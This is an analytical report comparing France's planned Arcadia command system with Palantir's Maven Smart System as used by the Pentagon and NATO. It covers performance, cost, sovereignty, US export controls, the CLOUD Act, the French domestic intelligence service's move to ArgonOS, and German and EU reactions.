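Until 2026 Maven's language tools depended on a single developer, Anthropic, whose Claude was the first leading model that the Pentagon could use on classified networks. Then, in a dispute over contract terms, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Palantir says its software works with any model, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. The French armed forces could face the same difficulty if Arcadia came to depend only on Mistral's models.

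### From Project Maven to core US software

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 and at first used AI mainly to analyse drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industrial partner. By 2024, according to *Project Maven*, people were describing the system's main technical contribution as data management, Palantir's speciality, more than image recognition.

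The Pentagon bought Palantir's software without an open competition. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, found a redacted notice justifying the purchase of the company's proprietary software on those terms. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for a prototype of the Maven Smart System. AFCEA, a military communications association, reports in *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* that the contract's ceiling rose in 2025 to almost $1.3 billion through 2029. CSIS writes that work on the Smart System joined the larger Maven contract only in autumn 2025, so it is unclear how much of the ceiling is for the platform. The Pentagon may also spend less than the ceiling.

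Maven's user base grew quickly. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 in 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Neither figure measures daily use. In August 2025 the U.S. Marine Corps bought a licence covering all its personnel, within five months of a request from its combat units, according to its *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025).

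On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, an approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for directing strikes, the Joint Fires Network. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. Each replacement removes some gateways but makes the Pentagon more dependent on one product.

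CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. The figure is good evidence that staffs could process targets quickly. It is weaker evidence of how quickly they could find targets, because planners had presumably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war began. It also does not show how many of the targets were correctly identified.

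An earlier assessment found that in US 18th Airborne Corps exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. This compares exercises with a war, and some of the improvement must have come from better sensors and networks. Still, no European command system has a public result close to this.

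Reuters (republished in The Jerusalem Post) reports that Ukraine has also used Maven widely against Russia. Maven's record there is harder to assess because Ukraine also has its own system, Delta, and it is unclear which tasks each performs.

Maven has not solved all of the Pentagon's data problems. It is part of a larger American effort to connect sensors and commanders across all the services and with allies. In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide this effort, that the services were duplicating work, and that restrictive data rules were hindering progress. France should expect similar trouble with Arcadia, since better software would not remove rules that stop one service from reading another's data.

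### NATO's version

NATO's communications agency, the NCIA, completed the purchase of a separate version of Maven on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists its purposes as targeting, planning, battlefield awareness, combining intelligence and speeding up decisions. The procurement took six months, one of the fastest in NATO's history, partly because NATO held no competition. An official at SHAPE confirmed this to Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, and said nine NATO countries were already using Maven in operations. The price is not public, and neither side would comment on the terms to DefenseScoop.

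NATO staffs first tried Maven in an exercise in May 2025. In August, more than 100 people attended training in Stavanger, Norway, with one course for ordinary users and another for developers, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). By March 2026, NATO had installed Maven at SHAPE and at the joint command in Brunssum, the Netherlands. The command in Norfolk, United States, was to follow in April or May. Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Adm. James Morley, told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do.

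Three months later, on 22 June, the system reached "full technical operational capability". The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) adds that it met all the requirements of NATO's operational command and gained full security approval for NATO's classified network. Arcadia has reached no comparable milestone. This status is technical, though, and software can meet every requirement while many officers still prefer their old methods. Col. David, who leads SHAPE's Maven team, told Forces News in November (*Melting the frozen middle*) that senior commanders supported the change but many officers of his own rank wanted to "stick with the PowerPoint". The same article says Maven had reached only *initial* operating capability. NATO's statement is better evidence of the formal status, though the article may give a fair impression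 of daily use.

Maven now has more than 10,000 users in NATO, David says in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. His team had eight people and expected to double in size. By June 2026 the team had connected 15 systems to Maven, and staff had built about 50 applications on it.

NATO also has a working example of the data-centric security that France wants for Arcadia. If a country supplies a commercial satellite image on condition that NATO does not use it for targeting, staff can attach a tag that keeps the image out of Maven's targeting screens. Lt. Col. Ash Lubecke, the team's head of AI, said this means an officer "can't even make the mistake anymore". That is true only if somebody attaches the right tag, but it is still safer than relying on every officer to remember the condition. In *Maven Smart System achieves full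 operating capability with NATO*, Rozouvan reports David's claim that the NATO version complies with the labelling standards STANAG 4774 and 4778. These are probably the two data-security standards that Palantir mentioned in its reply to Justel.

In June Justel said that NATO's Maven differs from the American one in its databases and functions, and has "certainly not the same performance". UNDEF's reprint of the briefing report contains no measurements of either version's performance. Justel wants allies to choose Arcadia, so he has a reason to play down NATO's version. He is probably right, though, because Maven's performance depends on the data it receives, and the United States does not share everything with 31 allies. NATO's version also supports models from Mistral and the American company Meta, whereas CSIS describes the American one as using Claude.

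If Justel is right, Maven's record with American forces in the war with Iran is weak evidence about the version NATO bought. By the same reasoning, if Arcadia matches NATO's version, it will not yet match the American one.

### What "equivalent" could mean

Two command systems could be equivalent if they perform the same tasks, if they perform them equally well, or if a staff could replace one with the other without changing its plans. Arcadia may meet the first test by the end of 2027. The second requires a trial in which both systems receive the same data, and no public account describes one. The third is the hardest to meet because it also depends on training, allies' systems and the staff's many habits. In the table, "unknown" means that no public figure or description is available.

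| | US Maven | NATO Maven | Arcadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Shared map, object detection, targeting, planning, language-model tools | Combining intelligence, targeting, planning; exact differences from US version unknown | Shared data, planning help, planned links to artillery; role in proposing targets unknown |
| Users | About 80,000 (CSIS estimate) | More than 10,000 | Unknown |
| Connected data | 179 sources at one command in 2024 | 15 systems by June 2026 | Unknown |
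| Maturity | Used in the war with Iran | Declared ready in June 2026 | Test versions; field version planned for mid-2027 |
| Deployment | Cloud and some field computers; extent unknown | NATO headquarters and data centre | Network of field servers planned; number unknown |
| Openness | Proprietary core; outside tools can connect | Proprietary core; outside tools can connect | Open architecture promised; contract terms unknown |
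| Cost | Contract ceiling of almost $1.3 billion through 2029 | Unknown | "Multi-billion-euro" in La Lettre; no official figure |

The figures for connected data are not comparable, because one system may contain many sources. The cost figures are not comparable either, because the American ceiling covers work that the French estimate may leave out, and the French estimate may include servers and radios. It is therefore not known whether Arcadia will cost more or less than Maven.

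The gap is widest in maturity and connected data, and probably much narrower in AI. Two of Arcadia's four named partners, Mistral and Safran.AI, already have products that work with NATO's Maven. ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026), an automated summary of a Palantir blog post, lists Safran.AI among four companies that NATO selected from over 80 applicants for an industry day in November 2025. This is a weak source, but David separately confirmed that a French company was among those connected to Maven. Arcadia could therefore use some of the same detection programs and language models. But neither company can sell France several years of connecting data and correcting faults while staffs use the system.

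Maven is also more open than French critics suggest, including Justel, who complained about closed systems. NATO staff can write their own applications, and companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain have connected products. But all these additions depend on Palantir's data layer, which no other company can replace while leaving the rest in place. Arcadia will be more open in this respect only if its contracts allow the Army to replace the hub software.

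### Whether Maven is centralised and Arcadia is not

Justel's main technical argument for Arcadia is that it will be "highly decentralized" and therefore harder to destroy than Maven, which he called centralised. His claim about Arcadia describes a design, since the Army is still buying data hubs and has not publicly shown that the system keeps working after losing some of them. Whether Maven is centralised depends on the version.

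He is probably right about NATO's Maven. David told AFCEA that the software runs on NATO's servers, "in our data center". According to ThreatCluster's summary, Maven runs on Amazon's cloud in Stockholm. Both could be true if NATO keeps classified data on its own machines and let the companies at the industry day work in a commercial cloud. Neither arrangement puts the software on a server in a brigade command post.

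The American version is harder to classify. *Project Maven* describes data moving between cloud and "edge" systems, meaning computers close to the troops or sensors. The Marine Corps licence covers tactical units as well as headquarters. Palantir also leads TITAN, a US Army project for truck-mounted stations that process sensor data in the field. TITAN is separate from Maven, but it shows that the company can build software for vehicles as well as data centres.

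None of this proves that Maven is decentralised in Justel's sense. A marine with a tablet may be using software that runs in a data centre thousands of kilometres away and becomes unavailable when the link fails. A computer in the field may process images itself but still need the central system to change a record. A system is decentralised in this sense if a unit that has lost its connection can still search its data, record new sightings and issue orders, then combine its records with everyone else's once it reconnects. Public descriptions of Maven do not establish whether Maven allows this.

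A central system is a sensible choice for SHAPE and the joint commands, which direct whole campaigns, mostly from fixed buildings with good wired connections. A single data store avoids most of the work of reconciling copies. NATO could guard against a missile strike by keeping a second copy elsewhere, which is simpler than synchronising dozens of field servers. Arcadia's design is better suited to the French Army's mobile brigades.

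Decentralisation may not remain a French advantage for long. If Palantir can already run its software near the front, NATO could ask for field servers in a later version.

### The commanders' judgement and the French reply

U.S. Gen. Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, told Reuters in November 2026 that he had yet to find another product that combined such diverse data and let staff make sense of it so flexibly. Other government and military officials told the agency that Europe has no exact equivalent in scale, deployment and operational experience.

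They are right about scale and experience, as the table shows. Grynkewich's view also deserves weight because his headquarters uses Maven, and he will be held responsible if its software fails in a war. But he was comparing Maven with what he had found so far, and there was no finished version of Arcadia for him to try. His remark does not rule out Europeans building a comparable system by 2028. He also has reasons to defend Maven, since his headquarters depends on it and he has made digital warfare a priority.

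The 2023 notice shows that the Pentagon bought Maven without competition, and NATO did the same in 2025, so the purchases do not show that Maven beat a rival either. A fairer comparison began on 7 July 2026, when NATO gave contracts for a new air command system to Palantir, to the American company Anduril and to Athea, the French company behind Artemis. According to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026), each company will install its product in NATO's systems, where evaluators will test it in realistic missions. The companies will then submit final offers, and NATO will choose one. Athea won its place in a competition, which suggests that NATO's buyers consider it at least a credible alternative for part of this work. If NATO chooses Athea, that would not prove that Arcadia equals Maven, because air command is a narrower task,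 but it would make it much harder to claim that Europe has no comparable supplier.

The speaker Lausson quotes in his headline wants France to refuse dependence on American products, and the chief of the defence staff has taken the same line on data. On this view, Arcadia does not have to be as good as Maven, because a weaker system that France can always use is worth more than a better one it might lose.

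Whether that is right depends on how much weaker Arcadia is and how likely France is to lose access to Maven. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Maven could do 90% of what a French staff needs and Arcadia 75%, and that usefulness rises in proportion. Arcadia would then be the better choice if the chance of losing Maven when France needed it were above one in six. If there were also a 20% chance that Arcadia failed to work, its expected usefulness would fall to 60%, and the chance of losing Maven would have to exceed one in three. The actual likelihood of a cut-off depends on contracts and American law. The calculation still shows that the French argument is weakest if Arcadia is late, and that national control alone does not settle which system is the better choice.

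The proportional assumption may undervalue Arcadia. France would be most likely to lose American support in an operation that Washington opposed, and it would then have no ally's system to fall back on. A basic tool might be worth far more then than a few extra functions in an ordinary NATO mission. But if Russia attacked NATO and the Americans fought alongside France, a slower system could lead to more deaths. France can reduce this risk by connecting Arcadia to Maven and using both, but then it has to pay for Arcadia and keep officers trained on two systems.

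Nearly everyone who speaks publicly about how Arcadia compares with Maven has an interest in the answer. Brommersma and Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘A new kind of power’*, report that Palantir holds contracts worth €1.4 billion in Europe. Oren (2026), in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*, reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology. David is responsible for the success of NATO's Maven, so he is unlikely to call it second-best. On the French side, Thales hopes to win a large part of a programme that La Lettre values in billions, and the Army needs money and foreign partners for Arcadia.

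Justel said European officers tell him that they chose Maven because they had no choice and would take a European alternative if one existed. This account also needs some caution, because he did not name the countries and an officer risks nothing by saying this to a French general. The Dutch arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, gave firmer support when he told Reuters that his country wants a European alternative within two years, though he expects to combine several suppliers and did not mention Arcadia in the remarks Reuters published.

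The most believable assessment may come from a person familiar with Germany's search for a similar platform, which has left Palantir off the shortlist. This person had good reason to praise the European products, but told Reuters that they would not match Palantir's capabilities, though they would be good enough.

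## Sovereignty: what dependence on Palantir would mean

Vautrin told the Senate in June that Arcadia would be a sovereign command system, according to TNW. A system can be sovereign in some respects but not others. For example, it can be French but run on American chips, or use an American program on servers that no American company can access.

If sovereignty means that a state can use, inspect, change and keep running a system without anyone else's consent, it can be assessed with seven tests. The table applies them to Arcadia as France would use it and to Maven as French officers encounter it in NATO headquarters, since France has not bought Maven for its own forces.

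| Test | NATO's Maven | Arcadia in French use |
|---|---|---|
| Whose law reaches the data | US courts can reach any copy that an American company controls | French law; US courts might reach copies held by suppliers with US business |
| Who can stop the software | Nobody remotely, according to Palantir; licence and update terms not public | France, if the contracts let it keep using the software after they end |
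| Who can read and change the code | Palantir for the core; NATO's right to inspect it not public | Depends on contracts the DGA is preparing |
| Who trains the models | Several companies, including Mistral and Meta | Probably Mistral and Safran.AI; origin of Berthier unclear |
| Whose staff run it | NATO's, with optional help from Palantir | French forces, probably with suppliers' engineers |
| Whose chips and cloud it needs | NATO's servers, possibly Amazon's cloud; almost certainly American AI chips | Army servers; almost certainly American AI chips |
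| What leaving would cost | High, and rising with use | Low today, but likely to rise in the same way |

### American warrants and the CLOUD Act

European critics of Palantir often cite the CLOUD Act, a US law of March 2018. ai-monitor's *#weristhierderdumme #palantir* (2026), a German blog post, gives the usual summary that under certain conditions, US providers must hand over data even from servers in Europe. Whether the law matters for Maven depends on those conditions.

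The act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Congress settled it by requiring providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. The rule covers companies that offer the public either communications services or storage and processing over a network, if they have enough ties to the United States for its courts to have jurisdiction. Investigators still need a legal order, which for the contents of messages and files is in practice a search warrant. A judge grants one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A provider can object that obeying would break another country's law, but the court may overrule the objection. The act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt the data they hold.

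A company whose software runs on a customer's own servers normally has no copy of the customer's data and no way to fetch it. It then has nothing to hand over under the act, which does not require it to build a secret way in. But the act does apply to data the company controls. If a NATO officer sent Palantir a crash report that contained part of a target list, Palantir would possess that part and a US court could order its disclosure. A remote administrator account is a harder case, because some American courts treat the practical ability to obtain data as control. Poland bought Maven from a local subsidiary, Palantir Technologies Poland, in November (*Experts criticize Poland's deal with Palantir*, Warsaw Business Journal, 2026). Such a contract does not rule out disclosure either, because the American parent may be able to obtain what its subsidiary holds.

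The location of the data is therefore the important fact for NATO's Maven. Col. David says the software runs in NATO's own data centre, which would leave Palantir with little to disclose. If some of the data is in Amazon's cloud in Stockholm, Amazon could receive the warrant, but if NATO alone held the encryption keys, Amazon could hand over only unreadable files. The 1952 Paris Protocol, which the United States has joined, also gives NATO some legal protection, because it makes the archives of an allied headquarters inviolable when they are kept on its premises. A rented server in a commercial data centre fits that wording less well.

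The United States has little need for a warrant to see what is in NATO's Maven, because an American general commands the headquarters that uses it and American officers work there. A French officer who enters a report in the system is deliberately sharing it with the United States. The CLOUD Act would matter more if France put purely national data into a Palantir product.

The act would probably require nothing of Arcadia's suppliers as long as the data stays on Army servers. But Thales, Airbus and Mistral all do business in the United States, so an American court might have jurisdiction over them if they stored French data themselves. Socialist deputies proposed a stricter rule for intelligence data in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. It would exclude any service that a company provides, hosts or configures if foreign law could make that company disclose the data. Read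 literally, the rule could exclude some of the French companies that the deputies presumably want to help.

US intelligence agencies also operate under other laws, so keeping data outside the CLOUD Act does not keep it safe from American spying.

### Whether Palantir could switch NATO's system off

The more urgent fear is that the software might stop working. In October 2026 Ukraine reported that Starshield, a military satellite service from Elon Musk's SpaceX, no longer worked on fast-moving platforms, which hampered Ukraine's interceptor drones. American and Ukrainian officials gave conflicting explanations. Some Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop striking Russian oil refineries.

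Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, Louis Mosley, responded within days. In an interview reported in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026), he said that Maven had "no kill switches" and that neither the company nor the US government could turn it off remotely. He also said that customers had full operational control and that many ran the software without Palantir's help.

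The comparison with Starshield favours Palantir. A satellite service passes through the operator's equipment, so the operator can refuse a user at any time, but software on a closed network receives no outside command unless somebody carries it in. If NATO's Maven runs on such a network, Mosley is probably right that nobody in the United States could stop it overnight.

His reported remarks don't cover slower ways of losing the system. A program may check a licence file and stop working after a certain date, without anyone sending it a signal. Without updates, security flaws accumulate until NATO's security officers have to disconnect the software. Connections also fail as the systems at the other end change. If each of the 15 systems connected to Maven in June changed its interface once a year on average, about six would have changed at least once within six months. NATO's engineers could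 repair some of these connections, but perhaps not those that depend on Palantir's code.

NATO could check much of Mosley's claim. It could run a copy of Maven for three months without any outside connection or help from Palantir, with its clock set past the end of the licence, and record what stops working. The terms of NATO's contract are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether NATO has the right to keep using the software after the contract ends.

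Arcadia should do better on this test, because the French government could order a French company to continue its support. But a Thales licence can expire just as a Palantir one can, and a French company can go bankrupt. The Army would still have one of Ukraine's problems if its command posts relied on an American satellite service to communicate.

### The American order of June 2026

European politicians and journalists took their main warning from a US government order to Anthropic, which had nothing to do with Palantir or the CLOUD Act. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it cut off access for everyone. Le Grand Continent's *Qu’est-ce que ChapsVision,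 l’entreprise française retenue par Paris pour remplacer Palantir ?* (2026) opens with this episode. deepset's *Europe is looking for Palantir alternatives* (2026), an AI vendor's summary of an article in the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche, calls it "the American AI ban" and treats it as proof of Europe's dependence.

The June order was an export control, which limits who may receive a technology. It was separate from the CLOUD Act, which concerns who must hand over data, and from the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

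Its legal basis was disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A European customer might well have won in court, but an army in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a judgment.

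Anthropic could cut off its users because the models ran on servers it controlled. A copy of Maven on NATO's own servers would have kept running through a similar order, as would Mistral's and Meta's language models if NATO had installed them there. The June order is better evidence of a slower risk, that Washington could restrict Maven's updates and support. It could do so without relying on the disputed theory about remote access, because sending software or technical data to a foreign customer is an export in the ordinary sense. The order also shows that such restrictions can affect allies unintentionally, since the legal provisions behind it were aimed at countries such as China and Russia.

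### Code, models and staff

Mosley's "operational control" means the customer decides who uses the software and when. It does not include the right to read or change Palantir's code, so NATO's engineers cannot repair a fault in Maven's data layer. France will have those rights over Arcadia only if the DGA buys them, and they will be useful only if the state also employs engineers who know the code well.

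A similar problem arises with models. A recognition model already on NATO's or the Army's servers keeps working if its developer leaves, but it gradually becomes less useful as the enemy introduces new vehicles and decoys. The owner then needs labelled images, computing power and the right to retrain the model. France has companies that can do this work, an advantage over most of its allies. But if only Safran.AI could retrain Arcadia's vehicle detector, the Army would still need that company's consent to update it.

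The objection to Palantir staff handling military data also applies to Arcadia, which weakens it as an argument for the French system. In *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements*, Desmarais quotes Vice Adm. Thomas Daum, who heads Germany's cyber command, as calling it "simply inconceivable at the moment" to give industry staff access to the national military database. Palantir says that the customer decides whether Palantir employees take part, and that they would be cleared citizens of the country concerned. This addresses the fear of foreign staff, but Daum objected to industry staff in general, which would also exclude engineers from Thales or Mistral. Arcadia will probably need such engineers in its early years.

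### Chips and cloud

Neither system is likely to pass the test on hardware. American companies, above all Nvidia, design nearly all the chips that run large AI models, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. No European company sells an equivalent in large numbers. Arcadia's field servers could store records and display maps without such chips, but they probably couldn't run a large language model at a useful speed.

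In *Europe at the Deftech Crossroads*, Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) write that Europe depends entirely on non-European companies for the platforms, infrastructure and informal standards of computing near the front. "Entirely" seems too strong, given the French data hubs, but even products for Europe's most protected data have American parts. For example, the German security company secunet is working with deepset and the American software company Red Hat to develop an AI cloud for classified information that uses Nvidia technology.

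Dependence on chips is still less dangerous than dependence on a remote service, because a chip that France has already bought keeps working. If the Army's hubs contained 200 AI chips and 5% failed each year, 50 spares would last about five years. A US embargo would affect the Army sooner if it wanted more hubs or larger models. Arcadia's design reduces dependence on cloud computing by putting servers in the field, provided that the Army doesn't use an American cloud company for backups or for training its models.

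### What leaving would cost

Besides the licence fee, the work of rebuilding applications and retraining users can keep a customer with its supplier. If an engineer took three months to rebuild each of the 50 or so applications that NATO staff have built on Maven, the job would take about 12 years of work. Retraining 10,000 users for two days each would take about 90 years of work. These rates are invented, but retraining could easily cost more than the software work, and it would be needed whatever the new supplier's nationality.

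The Netherlands has used Palantir since 2010 on what Boswijk, the arms procurement minister, calls a "very limited" scale, yet the government allows up to two years for finding an alternative.

Palantir has said it would welcome integration with Arcadia, but that does not commit it to building a connection by a certain date. A connection could be useful to a French corps, but it would not reduce NATO's dependence on Palantir. It could also create some French dependence on the company if French staffs came to rely on information that reaches them only through Maven. The French Army could limit this by keeping its own copy of whatever it receives and practising without the connection.

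The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?* reports that Adm. Vandier of Allied Command Transformation thinks NATO can reduce the risk of relying on one supplier by pushing companies towards interoperable systems and changing vendors when it is dissatisfied. Common interfaces do make switching cheaper, but exchanging messages with Maven is much easier than moving out of it, which would mean exporting every object and link and rebuilding the actions attached to them. To make the threat of leaving believable, NATO would have to pay for a second supplier or at least hold regular competitions.

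### The intelligence services' move to ArgonOS

France has already found a supposedly temporary American tool hard to replace. The DGSI, its domestic intelligence service, turned to Palantir's Gotham after the November 2015 Paris attacks and signed its first contract in 2016. Officials regularly called it a stopgap until a French product existed, according to Euronews, but the service renewed the contract in 2019 and 2022. The Next Web's *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival* reports that it renewed again in December 2025, for three more years.

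On 16 June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that ArgonOS, a platform made by the French company ChapsVision, would replace Palantir at the DGSI. In a reply to the deputy Albertini (2026), the government told the Assemblée nationale that it was "unplugging" Palantir, but this was premature. After Palantir pointed out that its contract remained in force, Lecornu's office clarified that the DGSI would keep using the American tools until ArgonOS was integrated. Landauro reports in *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says* that the integration is likely to take several years.

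Lecornu justified the decision by citing the order against Anthropic four days earlier, saying France could not depend on "the goodwill of some partners", in SOFX's translation. The order probably influenced the announcement much more than the choice of ChapsVision. According to Kurrant's *After The Fable 5 Cutoff, DGSI Drops Palantir For France’s ChapsVision*, ChapsVision had won an earlier part of the same DGSI programme in 2024, and the government says the competition was already under way when the service renewed Palantir's contract. These dates make Lecornu's explanation unlikely, though Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction* accepts it and says France acted because of the restriction. Palantir objected that the episode had no bearing on the DGSI's system, which it says runs on a closed network under French control, according to AI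 Brief's *Palantir pushes back after France names DGSI replacement* (2026), a summary of a Le Monde article. That objection is sound as far as a sudden shut-off is concerned.

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, had chosen ChapsVision's ArgonOS in May. Großwald calls this the same switch from Palantir to a domestic supplier, but ChapsVision is not a German company. *Germany chooses EU analytics company over US-based Palantir* (Biggs, 2026) describes the BfV choosing between suppliers and does not mention an existing Palantir system. ArgonOS connects an agency's own data with public sources, and the BfV will run it locally with no cloud connection.

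These decisions are good evidence that two demanding services consider a European product adequate for intelligence analysis. The evidence that a service can leave Palantir is weaker, because it rests on the DGSI alone, which has not left yet.

A command system would be harder to replace than an intelligence system. The DGSI can run Gotham and ArgonOS side by side for years, load the same files into both and compare the answers. A brigade staff in battle has no time to enter every order twice, and if only half of a division had moved to the new system, its units might follow different versions of a plan. An intelligence service also works mostly from fixed buildings and decides for itself when to change, whereas a corps has to keep exchanging data with its allies on the day it switches. Many analysts can wait if ArgonOS is unavailable for an hour, but a headquarters under attack can't wait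 that long for its command system.

The DGSI's handover will show how much of ten years' work in a Palantir system, including the links between records, another company can recover, which may be useful to the Army. The Army could also learn from how the dependence began, since each renewal was reasonable while no French product was ready. That history is probably the best argument against buying Maven for French forces as a stopgap until Arcadia is finished.

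### Karp's charge of recklessness

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has become ruder about such decisions. In September he said that French limits on American software were "backfiring" (Kitson, 2026, *Palantir chief says France's digital sovereignty push 'backfiring'*). On 27 November he told European journalists in Warsaw that giving up Palantir was reckless. He called the officials responsible for innovation in Europe half-idiots or cowards (Belfiore, 2026, *Demi idiots*). Poland had just signed its contract for Maven, worth about $300 million over five years.

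Karp profits if governments believe him, but a war could begin before the European product is ready. Poland borders both Russia and Ukraine, so it has more reason than France to value a system that works now over one it would fully control later. It is also less likely than France to fight a war that Washington opposes.

Karp's charge fits a government that drops a working system before it has another, which the governments he is attacking have mostly avoided doing. The DGSI is keeping Gotham until ArgonOS works, the Dutch have given themselves two years, and French officers will go on using Maven in NATO headquarters. France is taking a different risk with its national forces, which have no Maven to fall back on if Arcadia is late. Karp would have a much better case if the version due in mid-2027 slipped by several years and the Army had arranged nothing meanwhile.

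## Germany's position and the ways to share a system

Arcadia would make French forces less dependent on an American company, but German forces that adopted it would depend on France. Germany could run the software on its own servers, which would keep the data under German law and prevent anyone in Paris from suddenly switching the software off. French officials would still decide which faults to fix first, and the companies writing the updates would be mostly French. If the DGA bought the right to change the code, that right would belong to France unless Germany negotiated its own. French companies also need their government's permission to transfer military software abroad, even to another EU country.

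Germany could reasonably consider depending on France less dangerous than depending on the United States, because France needs German cooperation on too many other matters to cut off the German army lightly. But in June Vautrin put defence AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, and France does not share control of its deterrent with anyone.

EU law does not protect one member state from another's restrictions on changing a defence product. The regulation that created the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) in December 2025, published by the Council of the European Union, requires funding recipients to be free to change a product's design and replace restricted components. But this rule covers only restrictions imposed by countries outside the EU and its associated partners, so France would not break it by refusing to let Germany change Arcadia. Arcadia could therefore count as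 sovereign for the EU even if Germany were not free to change it.

### The German notes

German officials feared replacing reliance on an American company with reliance on a French one, according to internal notes that Politico reported on 3 September 2026. This account comes from TNW, which summarised Politico's article without seeing the notes. The officials wrote that Arcadia's data and technology came exclusively from French defence companies, and named Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. They also wrote that German involvement in Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts" to build a sovereign platform for combining data. But they accepted that Germany would have to exchange information with the French system so that whatever it built could work alongside Arcadia.

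"Exclusively French" is too strong. The French and German states both own shares in Airbus, whose defence division is based near Munich. The DGA had not awarded the main contracts, and one competitor, Systematic, is Danish. But the officials' main concern would remain even with a few German suppliers, because France would still write the requirements and sign the contracts.

Germany also appears to favour its own companies, a practice it objects to in Arcadia. Dumont (2026) writes in *Combat Cloud* that in July Germany restricted a €580 million tender to four German bidders: Helsing, MBDA Deutschland, Rohde & Schwarz and Hensoldt. The tender was for software to connect combat aircraft and drones. Thales could not bid, although it had worked on similar software for the joint fighter project. Dumont is very critical of German policy and relies on press reports for the figure.

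In June, before the notes became public, Vautrin had told the French Senate that Arcadia would meet NATO standards and offer an interoperable alternative to Maven. This would meet Germany's need to exchange data but not ease its worry about control. France could make a better case by pointing out that Arcadia already exists in test versions, and that building on them could save a second country years of work. If the contracts deliver an open architecture, German companies could also add their own programs. Germany can hardly object to French software as such, since its domestic intelligence service has chosen ArgonOS from the French company ChapsVision.

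When Germany buys a product from a French company, it negotiates its own contract and can insist on the rights it wants. If it joined Arcadia, it would instead be the second customer of a programme that the French state designed for its own forces. France could reduce this difference by offering Germany a copy of the source code, an equal say over the interfaces and some of the work for German firms, but Vautrin's reported remarks include no such offer.

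Merz and his defence minister, Boris Pistorius, were due to discuss Arcadia in the week after Politico's report. Meanwhile, the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, continued its own search. Its cyber chief, Vice Adm. Thomas Daum, said that same week that most of the candidates were German products. In November, Germany was still weighing domestic and other European options.

### Why the European Commission turned Arcadia down

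France also wanted the EU to recognise Arcadia as a European Defence Project of Common Interest. This status can bring the participating states EU money, and it would have helped France present Arcadia as more than a national programme.

The EDIP regulation sets eight criteria. A project must strengthen Europe's defence industry, for example through more cross-border cooperation, and contribute to military capabilities that the EU considers critical. It must take account of existing EU defence projects and of NATO's work. At least four member states must take part, and all the others, along with associated countries and Ukraine, must have a genuine opportunity to join. The benefits must reach a wider part of the EU and outweigh the costs. The project must also be particularly large or reduce a considerable technological or financial risk.

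Member states submitted nine proposals by the deadline of 29 May. On 3 July the Commission recommended five, on drones, maritime defence, space, air and missile defence, and the EU's eastern border. It found that Arcadia and three others did not yet fully meet the criteria. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) says that their objectives were not clear enough and that the projects were not mature enough. The Commission's assessment of maturity included the projects' ambition to bring together the variety of relevant companies and products.

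The remark about companies fits the German complaint about French suppliers. But the Commission gave the same explanation for all four proposals, including one for artillery and one for ground robots, so it is unclear which fault counted most against Arcadia. The accepted projects each involved at least 15 countries, and the drone project involved 26 member states and some other countries. The Commission did not say how many countries were involved in Arcadia.

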